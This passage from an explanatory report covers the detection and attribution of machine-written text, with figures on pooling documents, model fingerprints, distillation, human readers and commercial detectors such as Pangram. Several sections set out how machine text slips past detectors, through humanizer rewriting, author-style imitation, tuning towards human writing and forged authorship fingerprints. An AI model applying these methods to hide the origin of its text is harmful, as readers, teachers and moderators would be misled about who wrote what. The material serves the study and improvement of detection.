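where δ is the TV for one document. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of documents needed. This doesn't contradict the earlier bound. As the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains, extra samples increase the TV and so raise the ceiling on AUROC.

A simple model shows how quickly pooling can help. Suppose that a detector's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for both human and machine text. The average machine score is higher by 0.5. TV is then about 0.20. Averaging *n* independent scores leaves the gap at 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√*n*. The AUROC is

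$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{8}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. This gives about 0.64 for one document, 0.87 for ten and 0.96 for 25. Even 25 documents may not be enough to support an accusation, though. At a false positive rate of 1%, pooling 25 documents catches only 57% of machine sources, and it takes 50 to catch 89%.

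Chakraborty and colleagues reported that in one experiment, examining two documents at a time instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the normal model, doubling the documents would raise it only to about 0.81. They had trained a new classifier on the pairs, so pooling was probably not the only reason for the improvement.

### When the documents share an author

The theorem's independence assumption is hard to satisfy with documents from one account. Suppose a pupil naturally writes formal, even prose that a detector scores slightly too high. Averaging 25 of the pupil's essays reduces the chance variation between them but not the effect of the pupil's style, so the average approaches this pupil's usual score rather than the usual score for people in general.

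In the normal model, this appears as a correlation between scores from the same source. If any two such scores have a correlation of ρ, then *n* documents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many documents the analyst collects. The table compares independent documents with documents whose scores have a modest correlation of 0.1.

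| Documents | AUROC, independent | AUROC, correlated | Caught at 1% false positives, independent | Caught at 1% false positives, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 23% | 12% |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 57% | 17% |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.86 | over 99% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.87 | 100% | 23% |

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of documents provides no more evidence than ten independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent documents and conclude that detection remains possible but needs more documents. Their extension divides the documents into groups that are independent of one another. But if all of an account's documents form a single dependent group, the number required grows with the number collected, and the theorem no longer guarantees that any number is enough.

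The 2024 study shows that pooling can still work in practice, because each of its groups of human documents came from one author. Pooling ten documents instead of five raised the share of machine text caught from about 74% to 92%, but that text was unaltered. The results for text fitted to a person's style came from the test sets with one text per author, so they may overstate how quickly detection would recover on real accounts.

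One remedy is to compare new documents with the same person's earlier writing instead of with writing by people in general. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that schools often keep old essays, conference organisers hold several reviews by one reviewer, and social media platforms keep users' posting histories. This helps only if the analyst can be sure that the person wrote the earlier work themselves, and it doesn't help with a single letter from a stranger.

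### Mixed and divided accounts

Pooling also loses power when a machine wrote only some of the documents. Suppose a pupil wrote 20 of 25 essays and a chatbot wrote the other five. In the normal model with independent scores, the average score rises only a fifth as much as it would if the chatbot had written all 25. The AUROC for distinguishing this pupil from one who wrote every essay is 0.64, the same as for a single machine-written document. Even if pooling correctly flagged the pupil, it wouldn't identify which five essays the chatbot wrote.

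Deciding which documents belong together can be just as hard. In OpenAI's Rybar case, one operator's comments were posted by apparently unrelated accounts. If 25 comments appear under 25 names, an analyst who examines each account separately has only one comment to judge at a time, with an AUROC of 0.64. Pooling the comments could restore the AUROC to 0.96, but only if the analyst already has reason to link the accounts. Linking them because their texts look suspicious would be circular, since any large collection of human comments contains some with high scores. Account records could provide independent evidence of a link.

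A moderator who checks an account's average score after each post and stops at the first alarm has many chances to wrongly flag a human user. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) addresses this with an imaginary gambler who bets on each new text's score. The bets are fair if the writer is human, so the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one dollar into 100. Raising an alarm only when the gambler reaches 100 dollars therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, however long the moderator watches the account.

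If a machine's average score differs from the human average, the gambler's wealth grows and the test eventually flags the machine. But the same may happen to a person with an unusual style. Unless the test allows for differences between people, the bets aren't fair for that writer, and more posts only increase the chance of a false accusation.

### The average of many people is not one person

Correlation between a person's documents can also help the analyst. Suppose that half of all writers always use "whilst" and the other half always use "while". A model that perfectly matches the average of human writing will use "whilst" in half of its documents. Each document on its own has the same distribution as a human one, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing from a single document. Several documents together can still reveal the model, because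 no human writer in this example uses both words.

Ten documents from one account, however, are almost always enough to tell a human from the model. A human uses the same word in all ten, whereas the model chooses afresh each time and has only a 2 in 1,024 chance of doing so. TV for groups of ten is therefore about 0.998. A detector that flagged a high average rate of "whilst" would miss this difference, because the model's average falls midway between those of people who always use the word and people who never do. The analyst has to check whether the account's word choice is consistent.

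If it worked perfectly, training towards human text would produce a model that answers each prompt as a randomly chosen person would. The training pairs compare single answers, so nothing in them teaches the model to write as the same person from one answer to the next. Fine-tuning on one author's books could instead teach a model that author's consistent habits.

Text from today's models tends to cluster in style, while human text is more spread out. In their paraphrase-based study, Rivera Soto and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that needs no examples from the model under suspicion. It learns where machine text clusters and treats anything far away as human. The same clustering suggests that 100 accounts run by one model would write more alike than 100 people would, unless the operator gave each account its own style.

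It is hard to make a model write in a particular person's style by prompting alone. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models writing samples from about 400 ordinary people and asked for new texts in each person's style. The models often wrote in a generic tone, especially for blogs and forum posts, and more samples helped little. The imitations were closer for news articles and emails, where convention leaves less room for personal habits.

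Gupta and Ishihara found much the same when newer models imitated 100 reviewers chosen for their consistent style. Most models' imitations remained largely distinguishable from the reviewers' texts. Gemini 3 Pro's came closest, but they reused sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than the reviewers repeated themselves. A style detector might attribute such a text to the reviewer, but a simple search for matching phrases would expose it.

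Chakrabarty and colleagues' author-trained models did much better than prompted ones, but the test included only one passage from each. It remains unknown whether one of these models could write like the same person across 25 passages.

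## Can a text still be traced to one model rather than another?

Model attribution relies on differences between models, not on the differences between machine and human text used for detection, so either task can succeed when the other fails. For example, heavy use of participial clauses may show that a machine wrote a text, but it can't identify the model if every chatbot uses them as heavily.

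In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of seven models had written a summary of financial risks. It identified the right model for 98.7% of the original texts, compared with 14% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model had paraphrased the texts, and to 29.0% after they were rewritten in the style of company filings. A separate classifier still distinguished all the rewritten texts from human writing almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.9999. This was fairly easy because the human texts were paragraphs cut from annual filings, not summaries.

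In Anand and colleagues' comparison, commercial detectors classified most base-model text as human. But Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, could tell four base models apart with 87.3% accuracy, and three of those four were also in Anand and colleagues' comparison. An analyst who already knew that one of the four had written a text could usually identify which one, even if a detector classified the text as human.

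### What gives a model away

Sun and colleagues' main test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, 10,000 to train a classifier built on a text-embedding model and 1,000 to test it. They did the same with small post-trained versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and with their base versions. To see which kinds of evidence mattered, they then trained new classifiers on altered versions of the texts. The table gives the percentage of texts attributed to the right model.

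| Form of the text | Five chat models | Four small assistants | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Word choice alone is enough to trace most of the chat models' texts to the model that wrote them. Claude used function words such as "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models did.

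Formatting distinguishes the assistants from one another far better than it distinguishes their base versions, so post-training seems to add differences between models even as it moves them all away from human writing. The comparison isn't exact, because the assistants answered chat prompts while the base models continued web text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) gives a small example of how developers' methods diverge. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,000 words and the post-trained version used none, whereas an OpenAI model used 14 per 1,000 words.

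Sun and colleagues' classifiers reached 91% accuracy after paraphrasing and Armstrong's reached 53%, probably because Sun and colleagues trained theirs on paraphrased text, while Armstrong's was trained only on originals. When Armstrong added examples of the rewriting methods to the training data, a similar classifier named the right model for over 99% of rewritten texts. When trained only on the other methods, it was still right for 83% of the filing-style rewrites. The rewritten texts therefore still contained evidence of their source, but the classifier trained only on originals couldn't use it.

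A classifier in that position can also be wrong without signaling uncertainty. Armstrong tested one that could decline to pick a single source. It usually declined on paraphrased text, but it picked one wrong source for 41% of the filing-style rewrites.

With less training data, attribution is weaker but still well above chance. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used eight model families' responses to about 800 prompts. Its classifier identified the source correctly 81% of the time from the original responses, and 56% of the time after they had been fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues were right only 60% of the time when distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5.

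### New versions and missing candidates

An analyst can train a classifier only on existing models, and it may be less accurate on later versions. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained several methods on an old version from each of five model families and tested them on later versions. Accuracy for Sun and colleagues' classifier fell from 99.6% on the old versions to 72.0% on the new ones, and to 65.3% when the kind of writing changed as well. The corresponding figures for Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, were 99.7%, 84.3% and 74.3%.

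ATLAS adapts a language model separately to each family's text, then compares how probable each token of a questioned text is under each adaptation. It limits how much any one token can count. If one token were 1,000 times more likely under the Claude adaptation and 60 others were each 10% more likely under the GPT one, multiplying the probabilities would favour Claude, because 1.1⁶⁰ is only about 300. ATLAS instead gives a family one point for each token that its adaptation predicts best and a fraction of a point for the rest, so GPT wins by about 60 points to 55.5. In a smaller test, this limit added 4.6 percentage points to accuracy on new versions.

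Desai and colleagues asked five general-purpose models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, without giving them a list of candidates. The best three named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight labs. They rarely named the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It tended to name an older model from the same lab, which suggests that a lab's style carries over from one version to the next.

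The models' explanations associated GPT's news articles with hedged claims and no Oxford comma, Claude's with spaces around dashes, and Gemini's with stock names for invented people. Such small conventions could be easy to change in training.

### Model families inside a detector

A detector can pick up differences between models without being trained to do so. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) is a company's analysis of its own detector, Pangram 3.3.2, which was trained without labels showing which model had written each machine text. Even so, texts from the same model family clustered together in the detector's internal activity. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on that activity, using 500 texts from each of six families and holding back a fifth for testing. At the best layer of the network, the classifier identified the right family 91% of the time,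 compared with 17% for guessing.

These texts came from the same collection as the detector's training data, and each family's sample could include several known versions. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to performance on future models. Pangram's earlier *Announcing AI Identification* reported 93% for a classifier trained specifically to name the family, but the company later dropped that classifier.

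Good detection doesn't require the clusters either. Pangram 3.2 separated human from machine text better than version 3.1 did in the company's tests, but its family clusters were less distinct. An update that improves detection can therefore make a detector less useful for model attribution.

### Are the models converging?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, for example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Across 100 prompts, the average cosine similarity between two models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average.

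*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these figures lack a suitable baseline. The 50 answers would come from one model if the models were completely distinct, and from about 22 if a model's identity made no difference, so eight is far from either extreme. Even when answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

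Attribution can be perfect even when two models' outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, as the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) do. If one model always produced the first vector and another always produced the second, the sign of the second number would identify the model every time. The shared 3 represents everything the prompt contributes.

Modarres and colleagues came close to testing this, using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues and some prompts from the same collection. Given only a response's embedding, their classifier identified which of eight models wrote it 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84% when they subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' responses to the same prompt. The models gave similar answers, but the remaining differences were consistent enough to usually identify the model.

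Those differences may be shrinking. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied Sun and colleagues' method to academic abstracts and reports that differences between models are narrowing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) argues that base models already tend towards similar answers and that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies this tendency, so models could be converging without learning from one another.

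### When a student writes like its teacher

Some developers use *distillation*, training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and the student can pick up the teacher's style along with its skills. Sun and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the training answers mattered more to attribution than the base model did.

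A model trained on another model's answers can keep that model's style even after further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve models that developers had built by further training two models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its method traced all twelve to R1, including ten whose further training used no additional R1 answers.

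Ko and colleagues tested six student models with known teachers, and a version of ATLAS matched most of each student's texts to the right teacher's family. This helps in investigating distillation but makes it harder to find out which model wrote a text. The result also depends on which candidates the method can choose from. When it could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, it matched 85% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude. In Desai and colleagues' test, Fable 5.2 could name any lab, and it correctly named Moonshot for 77% of K2.6's texts.

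In that test, even the best models attributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. Suppose an analyst has equal numbers of texts from Claude and Kimi K3, and a model answers "Claude" for 98% of the Claude texts and 89% of the Kimi K3 texts. When the model answers "Claude", it will be right only 52% of the time, despite its 98% accuracy on Claude's texts.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Desai and colleagues found that models often name a famous lab when they don't recognise a text's source. But the models also cited traits specific to Claude, such as dry wit, far more often for K3's text than for that of earlier Kimi models. A separate stylometric analysis found the same shift.

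A student isn't an exact copy of its teacher, so adding it to the list of candidates can help. Modarres and colleagues' classifier distinguished three students from their teachers with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6%. Deliberate imitation also causes errors. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), rewriting caused classifiers to attribute 47% to 70% of texts to a chosen model that hadn't written them.

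### What a shared human target would do

Supervised fine-tuning on the same human writing would make several models indistinguishable if each learned the human distribution perfectly. With DPO, the result depends on β.

Take two models, A and B, and tune each to prefer the same human texts to its own. Dividing one model's ideal solution by the other's cancels the human term and leaves

$$\frac{\pi_A^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_B^*(y\mid x)}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p_A(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)}\right)^{1-1/\beta}$$

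where *p_A* and *p_B* are the models' probabilities before tuning. With β at 1, the exponent is zero and the models become identical. With β at 2, the differences shrink. With β at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the odds ratios between the models are as large as before but reversed. A classifier trained before the tuning would then tend to mistake each model for the other.

The table shows what happens to a feature that appears in 40% of human texts, for three models that start with different rates.

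| β | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 80% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 0.05% |

At the lowest setting, A and B both use the feature in almost every text, so it makes both easy to detect but no longer separates them. Model C started on the other side of the human rate and now almost never uses the feature, so the feature distinguishes it from A and B nearly perfectly. Overshooting should therefore hide differences between models that started on the same side of the human rate and widen differences between models that started on opposite sides.

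Real training stops well short of these ideal solutions. Sun and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT dialogues shows that a shared target can greatly reduce the differences, but one chatbot's prose is a much narrower target than human writing. Competing developers are also unlikely to use the same data. If one trained on novels and another on forum posts, the data would probably create new differences between their models, as the answers from Llama and Gemma did between the two copies of Qwen.

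No published experiment appears to have tested how well text can be traced to a particular model before and after tuning towards human text. The closest is *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), which tuned Qwen and Llama models on human answers from online forums. Supervised fine-tuning made their answers harder to distinguish from people's in all four tests, while DPO with human answers as the preferred responses had smaller or less consistent effects. But the classifier was used to tell models from people, not to tell one model from another, and it was not trained on any text from the tuned models.

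To settle the question, researchers could tune several assistants on the same two collections of human text, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO at several values of β. Copies trained for equally long on their own outputs would serve as controls. Every version would answer the same new prompts at similar lengths. Researchers would then train two classifiers to identify the assistant each version started from, one using only text from before the tuning and the other using text produced after it.

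If only the older classifier failed, the tuning would have changed each model's traces without removing them. If both classifiers failed, the differences would be gone or too small for these methods to find. StyleDetect succeeded with examples from an untuned parent model, which is some reason to think that even the older classifier might still work, although the tuning in that case didn't use human text. Comparing copies of one assistant tuned on different collections would show how strong a new trace the data leave. With 1,000 independent test texts from each of four assistants, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be less than one percentage point.

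## How well do readers and updated detectors keep up?

Most experiments so far have tested altered text against an unchanged detector. In everyday use, readers get used to how chatbots write, and companies retrain their detectors. Readers and detectors can now both recognise ordinary chatbot prose very well, but they do worse on text that imitates a particular writer. Retraining also can't easily cover a privately tuned model whose output the detector's makers never see.

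### Readers with practice

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether people or language models had written 300 English non-fiction articles. Half were by people and half by models, and each machine article shared its title and subtitle with a human one. Four of the readers seldom used chatbots, or never used them for writing. On the first batch of 60 articles, these four caught 57% of the machine articles but wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is barely better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at about four out of five.

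Five readers who often used language models for writing did far better, even without training or feedback on their answers. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Individually, they caught between 59% and 97% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human ones.

The hardest articles to detect came from OpenAI's o1-pro, which the researchers had prompted to avoid the signs of machine writing that these readers had listed. The table gives the percentage of machine articles caught, with each figure based on 30 articles.

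| Reader or detector | Ordinary o1-pro | "Humanized" o1-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 97 | 100 |
| Most successful reader | 100 | 100 |
| Least successful reader | 17 | 0 |
| Pangram | 100 | 90 |
| GPTZero | 77 | 47 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 87 | 23 |
| Binoculars | 73 | 7 |

The readers explained every verdict. They mentioned vocabulary in over half of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. Quotations in machine articles tended to sound like the surrounding prose. The humanized articles contained fewer telltale words but still used titles such as "Dr." more often than journalists do.

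The majority did so well partly because the readers looked for different things. Only one noticed that most of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone named Emily or Sarah. The least successful reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. A developer who trains a chatbot to be more conversational would fool that reader, even unintentionally.

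To find the upper limit of people's ability to detect machine-written text, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, had 19 students and researchers in language technology judge texts in their native languages. Their average accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages was 87.6%, ranging from 100% on Russian news to only about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Many datasets had only one annotator each, so some of this variation may come from differences between readers rather than languages.

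In most of these tests, readers saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one. That is easier than judging a single text, as a teacher with one essay has to do. If readers' impressions followed the bell curves in the earlier pooling example, 87.6% accuracy on pairs would correspond to about 79% on single texts.

The annotators then wrote new prompts to correct the differences they had noticed, such as a lack of concrete detail. Their average accuracy on the new texts was 72.5% across 13 of the datasets. Nineteen of 26 automatic detectors also became less accurate. The models were still weak at cultural nuance and at varying the length and structure of their texts.

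Wang and colleagues also asked ten annotators whether they preferred the human text, one of two machine texts, or none of them. They chose the human text about half the time. On datasets where people had trouble telling the sources apart, they chose a machine text at least two thirds of the time. The researchers interpret this as a preference for machine text when readers are unsure, but someone choosing at random among the three texts would also pick a machine text two thirds of the time. When annotators could clearly tell which text was human, they generally preferred it. An exception was a set of emotional questions from a Chinese forum, where three of four annotators mostly preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean.

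### Why readers and detectors miss different texts

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) shows that the way a model chooses its next word can make its text harder for people to detect but easier for software. A model that chooses from all possible words, according to their probabilities, sometimes picks a very unlikely one, which readers notice as a mistake. Restricting the choice to likelier words removes those mistakes but leaves the text with too few rare words, which software can detect.

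Suppose that 2% of the words people write are rare choices of this kind. A 200-word passage by a person would then contain none of them only 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). If the restricted model never uses them, their absence is strong evidence that a machine wrote the passage, but few readers would notice that they were missing. Readers are better at noticing contradictions and text that doesn't make sense, according to the survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020).

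Detectors can also fail where readers succeed. Binoculars, which measures how predictable the wording is, missed 28 of the 30 humanized o1-pro articles, while the panel of readers noticed the quotations and titles and caught them all. The tuned Llama's BBC-style articles also fooled most detectors but were easier for people to spot. Whether a text "passes for human" therefore depends on whether a person or a detector is judging it, and training that helps it fool one can make it easier for the other to spot.

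Language models are also becoming useful for detecting machine text. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook based on their experts' clues, its best version caught 78% of machine articles but wrongly flagged 11% of human ones. By late 2026, the best general-purpose models matched Pangram without a guidebook in Desai and colleagues' tests. Like people, these models can explain their verdicts, but their explanations can also mislead them. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before chatbots as proof that a text was human. On human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, its accuracy was 35% when it gave this reason, compared with 80% overall.

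### How a detector learns from matched pairs

Pangram's developers train their detector on pairs of texts. Aerts explains that for each human text, a language model writes another with the same topic, length and tone. If the human examples were diaries and the machine examples were recipes, a classifier could succeed by recognising recipes. With matched pairs, it has to learn how human and machine writing differ.

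Emi and Spero (2024) called the method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". A hard negative is a human text that the classifier has difficulty identifying. The developers repeatedly add difficult examples to the training data, along with their machine-written counterparts, so the classifier learns most from human writing that resembles a model's. According to the programmer Armin Ronacher in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), for the latest major version they also have a model edit parts of human texts so that the detector can learn to recognise mixed authorship.

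*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own error rates. Pangram 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of machine texts. The abstract also gives an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures must come from more than one test, because a detector with those two error rates on the same texts would have an AUROC above 0.996.

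Averages like these combine kinds of writing with sometimes very different results. Masrour and colleagues report that, in the company's tests, the previous version had false positive rates of 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.49% for poetry. They also warn that lists, instructions and templated writing are more likely than other text to be falsely flagged.

### Tests by other people

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open detector based on RoBERTa. They used 1,992 passages from six everyday genres, including novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, with machine versions by four models that were current in mid-2025. Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. Its accuracy largely held up on passages under 50 words and on text from StealthGPT,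 a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites machine text to look human. GPTZero and OriginalityAI were less reliable on both, and the open detector was unsuitable for any serious use.

The two economists also propose setting a *policy cap*, the highest false positive rate an institution will accept, and then adjusting each detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit and still caught machine text reliably.

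Epoch AI, a research group, more recently tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote some passages from a basic prompt and others imitating each author, based on five samples of that author's writing.

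| Detector | Human passages flagged | Basic AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Imitation affected detection far more than the choice between Pangram and GPTZero did. Pangram missed 10% of imitations overall, or 6% if verdicts of "mixed" authorship count as catches. It missed nearly half of Gemini's imitations of scientists, although that figure comes from only 33 passages.

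No independent test has been large enough to confirm a false positive rate of one in 24,000, but two studies are consistent with it. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English, which is compatible with any true rate up to about 0.03%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. The advertised rate would produce about one false flag on average in a sample that size, and two or more about a fifth of the time. But on that study's non-English benchmark, the detector caught only 71% of machine texts, far below the company's headline figure.

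A company's claims about its rivals need checking too. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false positive rate of 2.01% for GPTZero. At that rate, GPTZero would have flagged about ten of Epoch AI's 495 passages, but it flagged none. The two tests used different versions of GPTZero and different texts, which may explain the gap.

Detectors that agree on test sets can disagree on real documents. GPTZero and Pangram each classified 200 human and 200 machine texts perfectly in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), but they disagreed about 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Pangram labeled 108 of those 118 articles machine-written, while GPTZero labeled them human. The articles' true authorship was unknown, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

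### Preference tuning for the detector

The preference tuning that makes a model's prose harder to detect can also help build a detector. Dai and colleagues trained the scoring model in their detector, HLPD, to prefer human texts to versions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten, polished, expanded or generated from scratch.

To judge a new text *x*, HLPD generates alternatives by drawing a new token at each position, given the original tokens before it. It then calculates

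$$d=\frac{\log p(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the tuned scoring model gives the text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of the alternatives. If the text's log probability is −310, and the alternatives average −300 with a standard deviation of 5, *d* is −2. Fast-DetectGPT uses the same measure with an untuned model and treats a high value as a sign of machine writing, because machines favour likely words. Tuning the scoring model towards human writing reverses this, so HLPD treats a low value as the sign of a machine.

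The most useful comparison is with ImBD, an earlier detector that tunes its scoring model towards machine style instead. Dai and colleagues trained HLPD on the same human source texts as ImBD. HLPD's AUROC was 15% higher on texts that GPT models had rewritten, and 5.5% higher on text generated by more advanced models. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.92 is a 15% gain. When the prompts combined several tasks and asked for human-like qualities, HLPD's AUROC was 13.5% higher than ImBD's and 24.5% higher than GPTZero's. The researchers think this is because human writing is a steadier target than any one model's style, although the two detectors also used different training losses.

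These tests used ordinary assistants. A model tuned to prefer human text would be a much harder test, because it would have learned to favour the same features that HLPD's scoring model rewards. If the tuning had exaggerated those features beyond what is typical of human writing, HLPD might rank the model's text as more human than text written by people.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

Retraining detectors works for public models, but it takes time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram on scientific abstracts by GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March 2026. At first, the detector labelled only 34% of them as machine-written or machine-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Detection improved greatly after an update in mid-May, about ten weeks after the model's release. When it announced the update, Pangram (2026) acknowledged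 that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

The size of that gap is uncertain. According to Ren and colleagues, the company reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text around the same time, and the difference may come from the prompts or the length of the abstracts. New models often keep much of their predecessors' style, so not every release causes such a failure. But even an occasional ten-week delay matters when Anthropic can release Claude Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5.

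Ren and colleagues propose a detector that adapts to the texts it is judging. It trains on known human texts and an unlabelled batch that mixes human and machine writing. It learns to classify all the known human texts as human, but as few of the unlabelled texts as possible. The machine texts in the batch resemble one another and differ from the known human writing, so the detector classifies them as machine-written. On text from models that ordinary detectors hadn't been trained on, this worked about as well as training on labelled examples. Because the method needs a batch, it can't help a reader who has only one text.

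Keeping detectors current also depends on having up-to-date human examples. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained small detectors on abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones, all written before chatbots. An ordinary detector wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% from 2020. These were weak detectors judging single sentences, and Pangram's estimates for recent abstracts showed no sign of a similar problem. Still, companies can generate as much new machine text as they like, while human text from after 2022 is expensive to verify. They may have to pay people to write it under supervision, and paid writing may differ from ordinary writing.

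Private models are a more serious gap. Pangram's developers can buy access to GPT-5.4 or a commercial humanizer and train on the output. The Decoder reports the company's claim that Pangram 4 catches 98.8% of text from 13 common humanizers. The developers can't get training data this way from a model that somebody has tuned privately, such as the author-trained versions of GPT-4o. Pangram caught only 3% of the passages from those versions, which cost a median of $81 per author to tune and run. A later detector may generalise to such models, but the company can't check how well without samples of their output.

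### What a flag is worth

If a detector misses more machine-written texts, it is no more likely to flag people who wrote their own. But those people make up a larger share of everyone flagged, so each flag is less reliable.

In a set of 10,000 texts, 500 of them machine-written, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% wrongly flags about 48 of the 9,500 human texts, regardless of its *recall* (the share of machine texts it catches). If training for a human style cuts recall from 95% to 20%, the detector correctly flags 100 machine texts instead of 475.

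| Recall | False positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right | Machine share of unflagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 475 | 47.5 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 100 | 47.5 | 68% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 0.0041% | 475 | 0.4 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.0041% | 100 | 0.4 | 99.6% | 4.0% |

At Pangram's advertised false positive rate, nearly every flag would still be correct even if recall collapsed, but a clean result would be less informative. With recall at 20%, about 4% of the unflagged texts would be machine-written, compared with 5% of the whole collection, so passing the test would be almost no evidence of human authorship. For poetry, the first two rows are the relevant ones, because Pangram reported a false positive rate of 0.49% on poetry for its previous version.

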